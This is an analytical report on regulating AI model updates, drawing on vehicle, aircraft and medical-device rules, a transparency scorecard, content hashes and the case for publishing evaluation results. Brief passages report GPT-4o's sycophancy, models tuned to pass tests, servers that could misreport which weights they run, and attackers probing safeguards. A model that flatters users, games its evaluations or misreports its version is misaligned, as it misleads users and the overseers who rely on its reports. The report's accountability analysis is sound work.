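UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles in countries that apply it. The regulator checks the manufacturer's process for managing updates instead of approving each one. RDW's *Software updates* explains that the Dutch vehicle authority, or a technical service it appoints, audits that process. The authority then issues a certificate for up to three years, which it can withdraw early. Britain's approval authority also interviews people involved in the process, according to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

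Under this process, the manufacturer must determine whether each update affects any system that needed official approval, and whether the original test results still apply to the changed vehicle. If they don't, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. It also records the purpose of every update, the functions the update may affect and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021 text, copied by Glama) lets manufacturers use a software identification number for each approved system. The number must change when an update leads to a new or extended approval, and an inspector can read it through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) lists a proposal to revise the rules on these numbers. Amendments to the regulation became binding on June 4, 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026).

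*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires manufacturers to be able to tell users the purpose of an over-the-air update, how it changes the vehicle's functions and how long installation will take before the update begins. Afterwards, users must be able to find out whether it worked. The required information does not include test results. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier software or enter a safe state, but this wouldn't help if an update installed correctly and made the car drive worse.

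In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after a problem appears. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

These duties still apply when a manufacturer sends the fix over the air. In September 2021, Tesla released an update that helped its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. NHTSA was already investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and in October it asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall. Tesla had fixed a possible danger without the public report that a recall requires, much as an AI developer might retrain a model that had been giving harmful answers without disclosing the change.

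NHTSA can also check whether a fix works. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the cars a software fix. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into that fix after crashes involving cars that had received it.

### Aircraft: bulletins and directives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or airworthiness. For a major change, the manufacturer must submit supporting data and get approval, although the FAA delegates much of the checking to people who work for the manufacturer.

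A manufacturer can recommend an inspection or repair for aircraft already in service by issuing a service bulletin. A bulletin generally doesn't bind private operators in the United States, even if the manufacturer calls it mandatory. The FAA can make the work compulsory with an airworthiness directive, which it issues when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The directive identifies the affected aircraft, the required action and the deadline. The FAA usually invites public comment first, but it can send an emergency directive straight to operators.

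A compulsory notice can leave out something important. In November 2018, nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, the FAA issued an emergency directive to warn pilots that a faulty sensor reading could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down, and to tell them how to respond. The directive did not name MCAS, the software responsible, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

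Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. An international review later found that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments, which made the system's effects hard to recognise. In November 2020, another directive required new flight-control software before the aircraft could return to service. A formal approval process was in place throughout, but it depended on the manufacturer describing the change fully to the right people.

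| System | Who decides first | What the company files | What the public sees | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Maker | Test data with a submission; otherwise, records for inspectors | Labelling and summaries, without trade secrets | Seizure or injunction |
| US medicines | Company; the FDA can require a higher tier | Description, methods and data | Mainly labels and notices of approval | The FDA can stop distribution |
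| Vehicles under Regulation 156 | Manufacturer, using an audited process | Records that the authority can inspect | Purpose and changes to functions | Loss of the certificate |
| US vehicle recalls | Manufacturer; NHTSA can overrule it | Defect report | The report, in a public database | Civil penalties |
| US aircraft in service | Manufacturer for bulletins, FAA for directives | Technical data about the fault and repair | The full directive | Each flight can count as a separate violation |

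### A change plan for a chatbot's personality

Routine personality updates are the best candidates for a predetermined change plan, because developers make them often and can state in advance what they want to change. The plan below is for an imaginary developer. An outside reviewer approved it while fully assessing one version of the developer's chatbot.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
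| Permitted changes | Tone, length, formatting and stock phrases, through new example answers or new wording in the system prompt |
| Changes that need a new review | New reward signals, memory, tools, safeguards or routing; promotion for a new use, such as therapy |
| Comparison | Both the last fully reviewed version and the one now in use |
| Release | A random 5% of users for a week, then everyone |
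| Rollback | Within 24 hours, to the most recent version that passed every test |

The numbers in the next table are invented. The margin is the largest increase in bad answers that the plan allows over the reviewed version.

| Test | Prompts per version | Bad answers from the reviewed version | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user or endorsing a bad plan | 5,000 | 5% | 2 points |
| Unacceptable replies to people in distress | 5,000 | 4% | 1 point |
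| False answers to factual questions | 5,000 | 40% | 2 points |

The developer has to show that the true increase is probably within the margin. Suppose flattery rises from 5% to 6% in the test. With 5,000 prompts per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.46 points. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is therefore 1 + (1.645 × 0.46), or about 1.8 points, and the update passes. With 1,000 prompts per version, the same increase has an upper limit of about 2.7 points, and the update fails.

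This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the plan required only "no significant difference", the developer could make the test easier to pass by using fewer prompts.

The FDA's restriction on retesting is just as important. An update whose true rate of flattery is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer could repeat the test ten times with new prompts and keep the best result, the chance would rise to about 40%.

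The plan also needs to cover evidence other than scores. A written objection from an expert tester would stop the release until the developer had investigated it. Users' preferences could count in favour of an update but could not make up for a failed test.

During the trial week, the developer would compare the new version with the old one on live conversations. It would roll the update back if flattery or bad replies to people in distress were at least 1.5 times as common with the new version and the difference was too large to be chance. Conversations about distress are rare, so a week might not produce enough of them for this comparison. A good live result could not override a bad offline one.

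This rollback rule is stricter than the precedents it draws on. The FDA only suggests that makers consider whether they need rollback criteria, and Regulation 156 covers failed installations. The rule requires a return to a version that passed every test because OpenAI's April 2025 rollback reportedly restored a version of GPT-4o that was still sycophantic.

The plan would not have allowed OpenAI to make the April update as a routine change, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a new reward signal. The FDA's format, which links every planned change to a specific test, might also have exposed the missing sycophancy test, but only if the reviewer knew what to ask.

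Such a plan would also limit a developer's discretion. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol regressed on self-harm but launched because it did well in online experiments. Under the plan, an update that regressed as much could not launch on that basis.

### Who wants to copy these systems, and who objects

Proposals to regulate AI like medicine predate ChatGPT. In 2017, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" that could require some algorithms to be approved before sale. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged US senators to require an FDA-like safety review before companies widely release AI systems. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, used the FDA as a model for overseeing the most general AI models. These proposals deal more with approval at launch than with routine updates.

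Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes this approach, arguing that licensing and prior approval would slow innovation. The size of any slowdown would depend heavily on which system a government copied. A recall system, for example, doesn't require companies to get permission before they launch a product.

Medical regulators have been cautious about extending change plans. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for using them. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the forum thinks the plans could spread to other medical technology but warns that they make the first review more complex for both regulators and companies. The forum also limited the plans to changes within a product's original intended use.

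That limit is hard to apply to a chatbot. In one of the FDA's examples, software that helps doctors analyse skin lesions needs a new submission before the maker can offer it to patients. Chatbot users may ask about skin lesions, contracts or divorces. The developer can restrict what it changes but can't list everything the change may affect, as Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code showed. A change plan can therefore support a claim that an update passed particular tests, but not that it is safe in general. This is a good reason not to give a chatbot's plan the same legal weight as a device's.

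Frequent updates are less of an obstacle, because regulators designed change plans and audited update systems so that companies would not have to wait for approval every time. OpenAI's release notes record at least fifteen updates to existing models in about a year and a half, or nearly one a month. A 30-day wait before each would be a serious burden, and prompt edits that never reach the release notes would add to it.

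A bigger problem is that chatbots have no agreed measure of harm. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient became unstable, but reasonable people disagree about when encouragement becomes flattery. A developer and its reviewer could agree on a definition in advance, as in the imaginary plan, but they might choose a bad one. The developer might also tune the model to the test. The FDA reduces this risk for devices by asking makers to keep test data separate from training data, and secret or rotating test prompts could reduce it for chatbots.

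These systems also keep much of their evidence confidential. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe a device's planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but makers can leave out trade secrets. Regulation 156 likewise protects manufacturers' confidential information. This confidentiality is easier to justify when an inspector can demand the records and stop sales. The EU's AI Office has some comparable powers over AI developers, but the United States has no federal equivalent for chatbots. If lawmakers adopted the confidentiality rules without giving inspectors such powers, the public would have to trust developers to follow their own change plans.

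Vehicle recalls and airworthiness directives are better models for public notices. They identify the affected products, the danger and the remedy without publishing the whole design. An AI developer could do the same for a harmful update by naming the version, the dates it was in use, the harmful behaviour and the fix, without having to reveal how it weights its reward signals.

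## Whether outsiders can match a disclosure to the model being served

People who use AI models can read a published safety score and send requests to a model with the same name, but they usually can't confirm that the developer tested the version that is answering them. Car owners, by contrast, can check whether a recall applies to them, because the manufacturer lists the affected vehicles and every car has an identification number.

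Abraham and Bucknall call the missing link a chain of custody, the term courts use for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. They consider the chain complete when an evaluation meets three conditions:

1. The developer names the exact snapshot it tested, so that a tester knows which version to call.
2. Outsiders can still reach that snapshot through the API.
3. The developer describes its method well enough for someone else to repeat the test. Otherwise, a tester who gets a different score can't tell whether the model or the test has changed.

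Most closed models stop meeting the second condition once developers retire them, and some evaluations never meet it. Developers often measure dangerous abilities on a version they haven't trained to refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scored disclosure from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, includes an example from the system card for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The 71% that OpenAI reported on a software engineering test came from a "helpful-only" version of o3, not the one customers could use. OpenAI has good reason not to release that version, but outsiders can't repeat the test without it.

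### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which covers nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, including Amazon Bedrock and Replicate, that serve other companies' models. The scorecard assesses the developers on 29 questions, on subjects from version names to retirement policies, and the hosts on four separate questions.

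One rater answered the questions using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. They also searched for counterexamples when every developer scored zero on a question.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere, with 22, has a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because the two questions about chatbots don't apply to it.

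| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
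| Names the snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders trace an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to particular versions | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

Most of these developers test their models and publish the results, so the broken link between their disclosures and the models they serve isn't a sign that they neglect safety testing. Adding an identifier to a system card would take almost no work compared with running the tests. The changelog results are also consistent with the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, for which OpenAI mentioned only style in its release note.

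Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it evaluated. In the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, it says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier always refers to the same weights. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but not all the figures describe the model customers use. Abraham and Bucknall therefore call Anthropic's disclosure partial, although they give it the full point.

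The finding that no developer lets outsiders trace a response to an evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the question. The scorecard asks whether outsiders can use public information to match the deployed model to a published safety evaluation, and Opus 4.7 arguably passes. Abraham and Bucknall also require a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use match the ones the developer tested, and they found no developer that offers this. Their stricter standard is closer to what users need, but it measures only whether developers offer proof, and a customer of Opus 4.7 still has better information than a customer of most other models.

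### Trying to trace GPT-5

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their worked example because OpenAI documented it extensively. An auditor might want to know whether GPT-5's published safety scores apply to the model inside a company's software.

1. The auditor opens the forty-page system card and finds safety scores by category for several variants of GPT-5.
2. The scores are for `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`. These are names for families of models, and OpenAI can change the model behind them.
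3. The auditor checks the API, which offers a dated snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The date is the day GPT-5 launched, so this may well be a version OpenAI tested, but the card doesn't identify the snapshot behind the scores.
4. The auditor looks for the content policy that applied during the tests. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service and aren't tied to a snapshot, so the auditor can't match a revision of the policy to the scores.
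5. The auditor considers running the tests again, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its service to develop competing products, which could discourage some kinds of benchmarking.

OpenAI could fix the third step by printing the snapshot's identifier beside each set of scores. The fifth step is harder to fix because the auditor would need permission, OpenAI's test prompts and its grading method.

ChatGPT users had even less information for identifying the model, because OpenAI updated GPT-5 eight days after it published the card and they had no snapshot identifier to compare. OpenAI's October addendum was more helpful because it dated the versions it scored, so a user who knew the date of a conversation could at least make a good guess about which scores applied.

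### Limits of the scorecard

In one of the scorecard's most relevant results, Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine developers document changes in the behaviour of particular versions, but they give the score as three out of nine in the same sentence. Both figures are a minority, so their conclusion holds, but the evidence audit evidently missed this mistake.

The total scores are a poor guide to whether outsiders can match a disclosure to the model being served. A numeric question, such as how many days' notice customers get before a retirement, can be worth three points, while naming the evaluated snapshot is worth one. A developer could therefore raise its score more by extending a notice period than by saying which model it tested. Cohere scores close to the top without naming an evaluated snapshot.

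The rater could also see only what developers make public, so a developer could score zero even if it kept perfect internal records linking every answer to an evaluation. Meta's API was in preview or behind a waitlist for part of the study, so the rater could not check some of its practices directly. The results are also somewhat dated, because Abraham and Bucknall consulted many of the documents in May 2026, before the launches of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.

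### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader survey gives some idea of how much a second rater might have changed the results of the Silent Updates Scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to environmental impact. Two people scored each indicator independently and disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores. At that rate, two raters would disagree on about three of the Scorecard's 29 answers for each developer. That could easily reverse the order of OpenAI and Cohere but would be unlikely to put Meta ahead of either.

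Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has come out three times since 2023. The newest edition on the project's results page is from December 2025. A journal published that edition in 2026, so a 2026 citation refers to the same scores.

Two of the indicators deal directly with changes to models. A company earns the change-log point by publishing a version-by-version record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements". It earns the versioning point by disclosing how it labels, updates and retires versions and how it tells users. Both are among eight indicators about release, which also cover risk thresholds and terms of use.

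| Company | Versioning protocol | Release indicators, out of 8 | Overall, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 8 | 95 |
| Writer | Yes | 7 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 7 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 6 | 46 |
| Google | Yes | 7 | 41 |
| Amazon | No | 6 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | No | 5 | 32 |
| Meta | No | 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 5 | 26 |
| Mistral | No | 3 | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | 5 | 14 |
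| xAI | No | 4 | 14 |

All 13 companies earned the change-log point, but the standard is low. A company can meet it by listing only improvements, and it doesn't have to include scores. The Index's example of a good entry does include them, reporting that a model's score on the mathematics test MATH rose from 62% to 82%.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave OpenAI credit for its model release notes. OpenAI's submission, reproduced by Stanford CRFM, described them as a page that "chronicles every model update". The page leaves out several updates, however. The Index can show that a changelog exists, but a reader would have to compare the changelog with other records to find out whether it is complete.

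Amazon had the versioning point in 2024 but lost it in 2025. In 2024 it told the Index it would notify customers of new Titan versions and give them time to migrate. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for Titan's successors, the Nova models, although Amazon Bedrock still labels each model with its life cycle stage.

The Index is most useful on the third condition, whether outsiders can repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues required companies to release the code and prompts needed to reproduce all of their results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM did so for capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. No company did so for tests of its mitigations, the training meant to make a model safer. OpenAI had published code for some standard benchmarks, but that code did not cover every capability test of o3, and it left out some risk tests, such as one that measured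 hacking ability on a simulated computer network.

Published test prompts can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't judge how large this problem already is. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing the method and a sample of prompts and letting a few outside testers use the rest. That would not have earned a point on the Index, but it would let those testers repeat the test.

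Comparisons of the overall scores need some caution. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and several became stricter. Companies that filled in their own reports also had an advantage, since they could disclose information that was not yet public. The seven that did so scored about twice as high on average as the six whose reports Wan and colleagues compiled. Anthropic was one of those six but still outscored OpenAI, which filled in its own report.

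### Promises and content hashes

When OpenAI cut the price of o3 in June 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that the weights were the same and "not quantized". Quantization stores weights with less precision, which makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Sanders added that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name and never silently changed models in the API, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`.

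That information is clear and useful, but customers had to take it on trust. It also applies better to dated snapshots than to aliases. OpenAI told Stanford CRFM that plain names such as `o3` are aliases and that OpenAI automatically upgrades all calls to them.

The host Replicate uses a stronger identifier. It labels each version of a deployed model with a content hash, a string calculated from the version's files, so changing a single number in the weights would produce a different hash. Replicate also keeps older versions available, which lets an evaluator record the hash with the test results and call the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they scored, and they argue that Replicate's system shows it is technically feasible to bind an evaluation to a model.

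Developers could let outsiders match a disclosure to the model being served without revealing its weights. OpenAI or Anthropic could calculate a hash from the model's private files, print it in the system card and return it with every answer. A customer who received a different hash would know that the published scores belonged to another version.

A matching hash would prove much less, because the customer can't calculate it without the files and sees only the string that the company sends. A server could report the correct hash while running different weights, through dishonesty or a configuration error. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator using Replicate can verify that the served version is identical to the tested one, but the evaluator still relies on Replicate to label its versions truthfully. If the weights are public, the evaluator can at least download them and compare that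 model's answers with the served model's.

A hash also covers only the files that go into it. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code would have left a hash of the weights unchanged. A developer could include the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules in the hash, but then every corrected typo would change it, and nobody could tell from the hash whether an edit was trivial or serious. Even identical files can produce different answers if the software that runs them is faulty, as it was at Anthropic in August 2025.

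Publishing a hash would still make a developer more accountable, because an inspector with access to the servers could calculate the hash independently and detect a false one. Regulators with powers to demand information, such as the EU's AI Office, would have a specific claim to check.

Third-party hosts add another step between a developer's disclosure and the model being served. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses that it serves the model in MXFP4, a compressed four-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. A safety score from one service may therefore be wrong for another, even if both start with the same weights.

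The scorecard makes the hosts look more alike than they are, because it gives the same credit for a promise that an identifier won't change as for a hash calculated from the files. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four. Only Together AI discloses the precision of its models, so each of the other five must have earned all three remaining points, including the one for immutable identifiers or content hashes. Of those five, only Replicate has hashes.

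Outsiders can also look for changes by sending a model the same prompts at regular intervals. This can reveal a change but can't rule one out. If an update alters the answers to one in every 1,000 prompts, a test of 500 random prompts would miss it about 61% of the time, even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Real models' answers vary, so testers also have to distinguish a change in the model from chance. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed, where the API allows it, reduces that variation but doesn't guarantee that the same snapshot is still in use.

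### Terms of use that restrict testing

A technically sound test may still break a developer's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions that could affect benchmarking in six of the nine developers' terms. Cohere's are the most direct, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products that could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

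The scorecard treats both kinds of restriction alike, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A university researcher who measures how often a model flatters people is not obviously building a competitor, and only one of the six developers explicitly mentions benchmarking. But vague terms can also discourage research. A small team may not be able to afford legal advice, and if it loses its account, it loses access to the model it was studying.

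In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products. According to Abraham and Bucknall, press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that developers do enforce these clauses, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat academics, because OpenAI is one of Anthropic's closest competitors.

Cohere and Together AI disclose more about their models than most companies but give customers less freedom to check what they are served. Cohere has the highest percentage on the scorecard. Together AI is the only host to disclose the precision of its models, but its terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

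Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a fixed period. If they had to give notice in advance, the developer could treat their accounts differently during the test, and the results might not describe the model that everyone else was using.

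## The case for publishing evaluation results with every update

Outside testers could check only a few updates even with legal protection, so most people would still depend on what developers publish. The case for publishing evaluation results with every update, for both the new version and the one it replaces, has four premises:

1. People rely on a model to keep behaving as it did.
2. A small update can change its behaviour in ways the developer misses.
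3. Outsiders could use published results to notice or avoid harm.
4. The benefits exceed the costs.

### People rely on stable behaviour

Businesses build software around a model's typical behavior as well as its abilities. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, describes applications that call a model five times for one question, to check it for safety, classify it, rewrite it, answer it from retrieved documents and format the answer. An update can disrupt any of these steps. If each still works 98% of the time and failures are independent, all five work together only about 90% of the time.

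People also depend on behaviour they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met requirements that a prompt stated or left out. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write answers easy to skim. Large regressions were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out as for those it stated.

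Customers who need stability can pin a snapshot, but that doesn't remove the need to publish evaluation results. ChatGPT users can't pin one, the safety classifiers around a pinned snapshot can still change, and the snapshot is eventually retired. Other users may want the model to improve, and most updates in the same study left behaviour stable or better, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases.

### Small updates can have wide effects

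Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained open models for narrow purposes and measured what else changed. Adapting a Qwen model to medicine raised its accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points but changed 9.9% of its answers on them. By their figures, out of every 1,000 such questions, the update corrected 44 wrong answers, made 33 right answers wrong, and replaced 22 wrong answers with different wrong ones. An overall score would show only the net gain of 11 correct answers.

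OpenAI made a similar misjudgement in April 2025, when it did not proactively announce an update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Some updates are small, however. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that grade search results and found a regression rate of only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Usama and Qadir worked mainly with multiple-choice questions and models much smaller than the leading ones. One of their training methods, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, caused much less spillover in strong models.

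These results weaken the premise but don't refute it. The 2.3% figure applies to one grading prompt, and another prompt produced much higher regression rates for nearly every model family. The effect of an update therefore depends partly on customers' prompts, and the developer can't test them all.

### Outsiders could use the results

If a company knows which scores fell after an update, it knows what to retest first. In Chishti and Oyinloye's trial, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but its version the next day failed a test for safe encoding. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but with no dated notice or results to consult, they couldn't rule out ordinary variation in the model's answers.

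Publishing test results won't reveal a change that the tests miss. If OpenAI had published every score for the April 2025 update, readers would have seen mostly good results. The list of tests would have been more useful, because an outside researcher could have noticed that none of them measured sycophancy. So developers need to publish what they did and didn't test, as well as the scores.

Behaviour may also be too hard to summarise. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable, and suspects that evaluations are noisy because nobody has properly defined what they should measure. OpenAI had the same difficulty in 2024, when it could not say exactly how GPT-4o's answers had changed. The best evidence for this objection comes from Usama and Qadir, who found that grouping requests differently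 on the server changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses in open-ended chat. Readers would therefore learn very little from an announcement that an update had changed 15% of answers.

A developer can run a specific test on the old and new versions of a model and publish both scores, without having to summarise everything. Even if the test defines flattery imperfectly, it can show that flattery has doubled, as long as the definition stays the same.

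Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor, thinks that most readers would ignore the results. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises his book with Carl Schneider, which calls mandated disclosure perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". Each notice leaves people with less attention for the others. US regulators designed a much clearer mortgage form, but borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms.

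In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb accepts much of this criticism but thinks governments should test which disclosures work rather than abandon disclosure. Evaluation results also have a different audience from mortgage forms. Lambert, quoted by Fortune (2025), wrote that "the people who need information on the model are people like me", meaning researchers who follow AI closely.

Ben-Shahar replies that reliable experts who advise the public don't need mandated disclosure to do their work. This argument is less convincing for AI updates. An expert can review a new car without the manufacturer's help, but comparing two versions of ChatGPT requires access to both, and OpenAI usually withdraws the old one.

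Abraham and Bucknall concede that published tests can also become targets. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of prompts and on a fresh one. If a model improves only on the fixed set, the developer may have trained it to the test. A developer could also publish a hash of its secret prompts before training and reveal the prompts later, so outsiders could confirm it had not swapped them.

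### The benefits exceed the costs

Developers have usually already tested a retrained model, so publishing the scores takes little extra work. Testing every edit to a system prompt would take more. There would also be false alarms, because some scores on a long list will fall by chance. Publishing sample sizes and margins of error would help readers ignore these drops.

Details might also help rivals and people trying to evade safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended Fable 5's hidden safeguard, arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard and that an invisible one can be narrower. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains how the probing might work. Automated attacks try many prompts and learn from each success or failure, so a message that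 a safeguard has triggered gives them the feedback they need.

The same essay also gives the best reply. Users can't report false alarms they never see, so the developer loses information it needs to make the safeguard more precise, and the safeguard could grow broader without anyone outside the company noticing. By contrast, Anthropic knowingly launched its biology safeguard for Fable 5 with a high rate of false alarms, but users could see them, and two months later the company narrowed the safeguard. Anthropic's argument is also about telling users when a safeguard triggers on a particular request, and publishing an overall false alarm rate would help an attacker much less.

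Rivals can learn little from a score about how a developer achieved it, and developers already publish many such scores when they launch a model.

Candour can lead to blame and lawsuits. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist their proposal partly because it would expose them to more audits. Georgetown Law cites OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy tests as a sign that the company released the April update too early. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, used OpenAI's policy documents to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of their amended complaint.

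Publishing results carries substantial legal risk. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. But withholding results offers limited protection, because investigators can demand internal records, as the 42 attorneys general did in June. A more serious danger is that a company might avoid tests whose results it would have to publish. A rule that named the required tests, or made developers list the ones they skipped, would reduce that incentive.

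The last objection comes from research on ordinary software. *Streamlining change approval*, from the DORA research programme on software delivery, recommends peer review, continuous testing and rapid correction over formal approval by outsiders. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, calls approval by an external body "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

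This is a good argument against making developers wait for permission, but they could publish evaluation results on the same day as the update. Publication could even speed up detection, because users would know what to watch for. Rollback also can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

DORA does report that burdensome procedures encourage teams to release larger batches of changes less often. If publishing results took weeks of work, AI developers might likewise combine more changes in each update, which would make faults harder to trace. The four premises therefore support a quick, largely automatic report for each update much more strongly than a full system card.

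### The charge of safety-washing

A company can publish results that improve its reputation but don't inform anyone. *Beware safety-washing* compares this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), the related term ethics-washing means using ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) counts concealing known failures as a form of AI washing, and adds that both AI washing and greenwashing exploit claims that outsiders find hard to check.

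Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. Such grades give developers a motive to appear transparent, but that motive doesn't prove the charge.

One commenter on *Beware safety-washing* objected that safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing, because anyone can measure a factory's emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. This is less of a problem for updates, because outsiders can ask whether a developer knew that a score had fallen and left it out, even without a complete theory of safety.

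The best evidence of safety-washing would be a pattern of publishing good results and withholding bad ones. Published tests that never affected a launch, or results that always came too late to be useful, would also count against a developer. Anthropic's March 2026 notice about Claude Code partly fits this description because it left out the company's own finding of slightly lower intelligence.

Results that embarrass the developer and arrive in time to help users would be evidence against the charge. OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 Sol had regressed on self-harm is one example. Another is the Fable 5 system card's paragraph about hidden safeguards, which Anthropic's critics used as their evidence. OpenAI also failed to mention in its May 2026 release note that GPT-5.5 Instant had become much safer on sexual content involving minors, an improvement that a company interested only in its reputation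 would have advertised.

The charge therefore applies better to some individual notices than to whole companies. An auditor who could compare a developer's internal results with its published ones could determine in more cases whether the charge is true.

### Intermediate options

| Option | What it protects | Who can act on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for auditors only | Secret test prompts and details of safeguards | Auditors, and regulators if auditors report to them | Users can't adjust their own work |
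| Delayed publication | Safeguards with weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed | Researchers and people investigating past harm | Users learn too late to avoid a bad version |
| Fixed regression tests | Developers' time, because the tests can run automatically | Anyone comparing versions | New kinds of fault go unnoticed |
| Brief notes for minor changes | Readers' attention | Users who notice a problem and want a possible cause | The developer decides what is minor |

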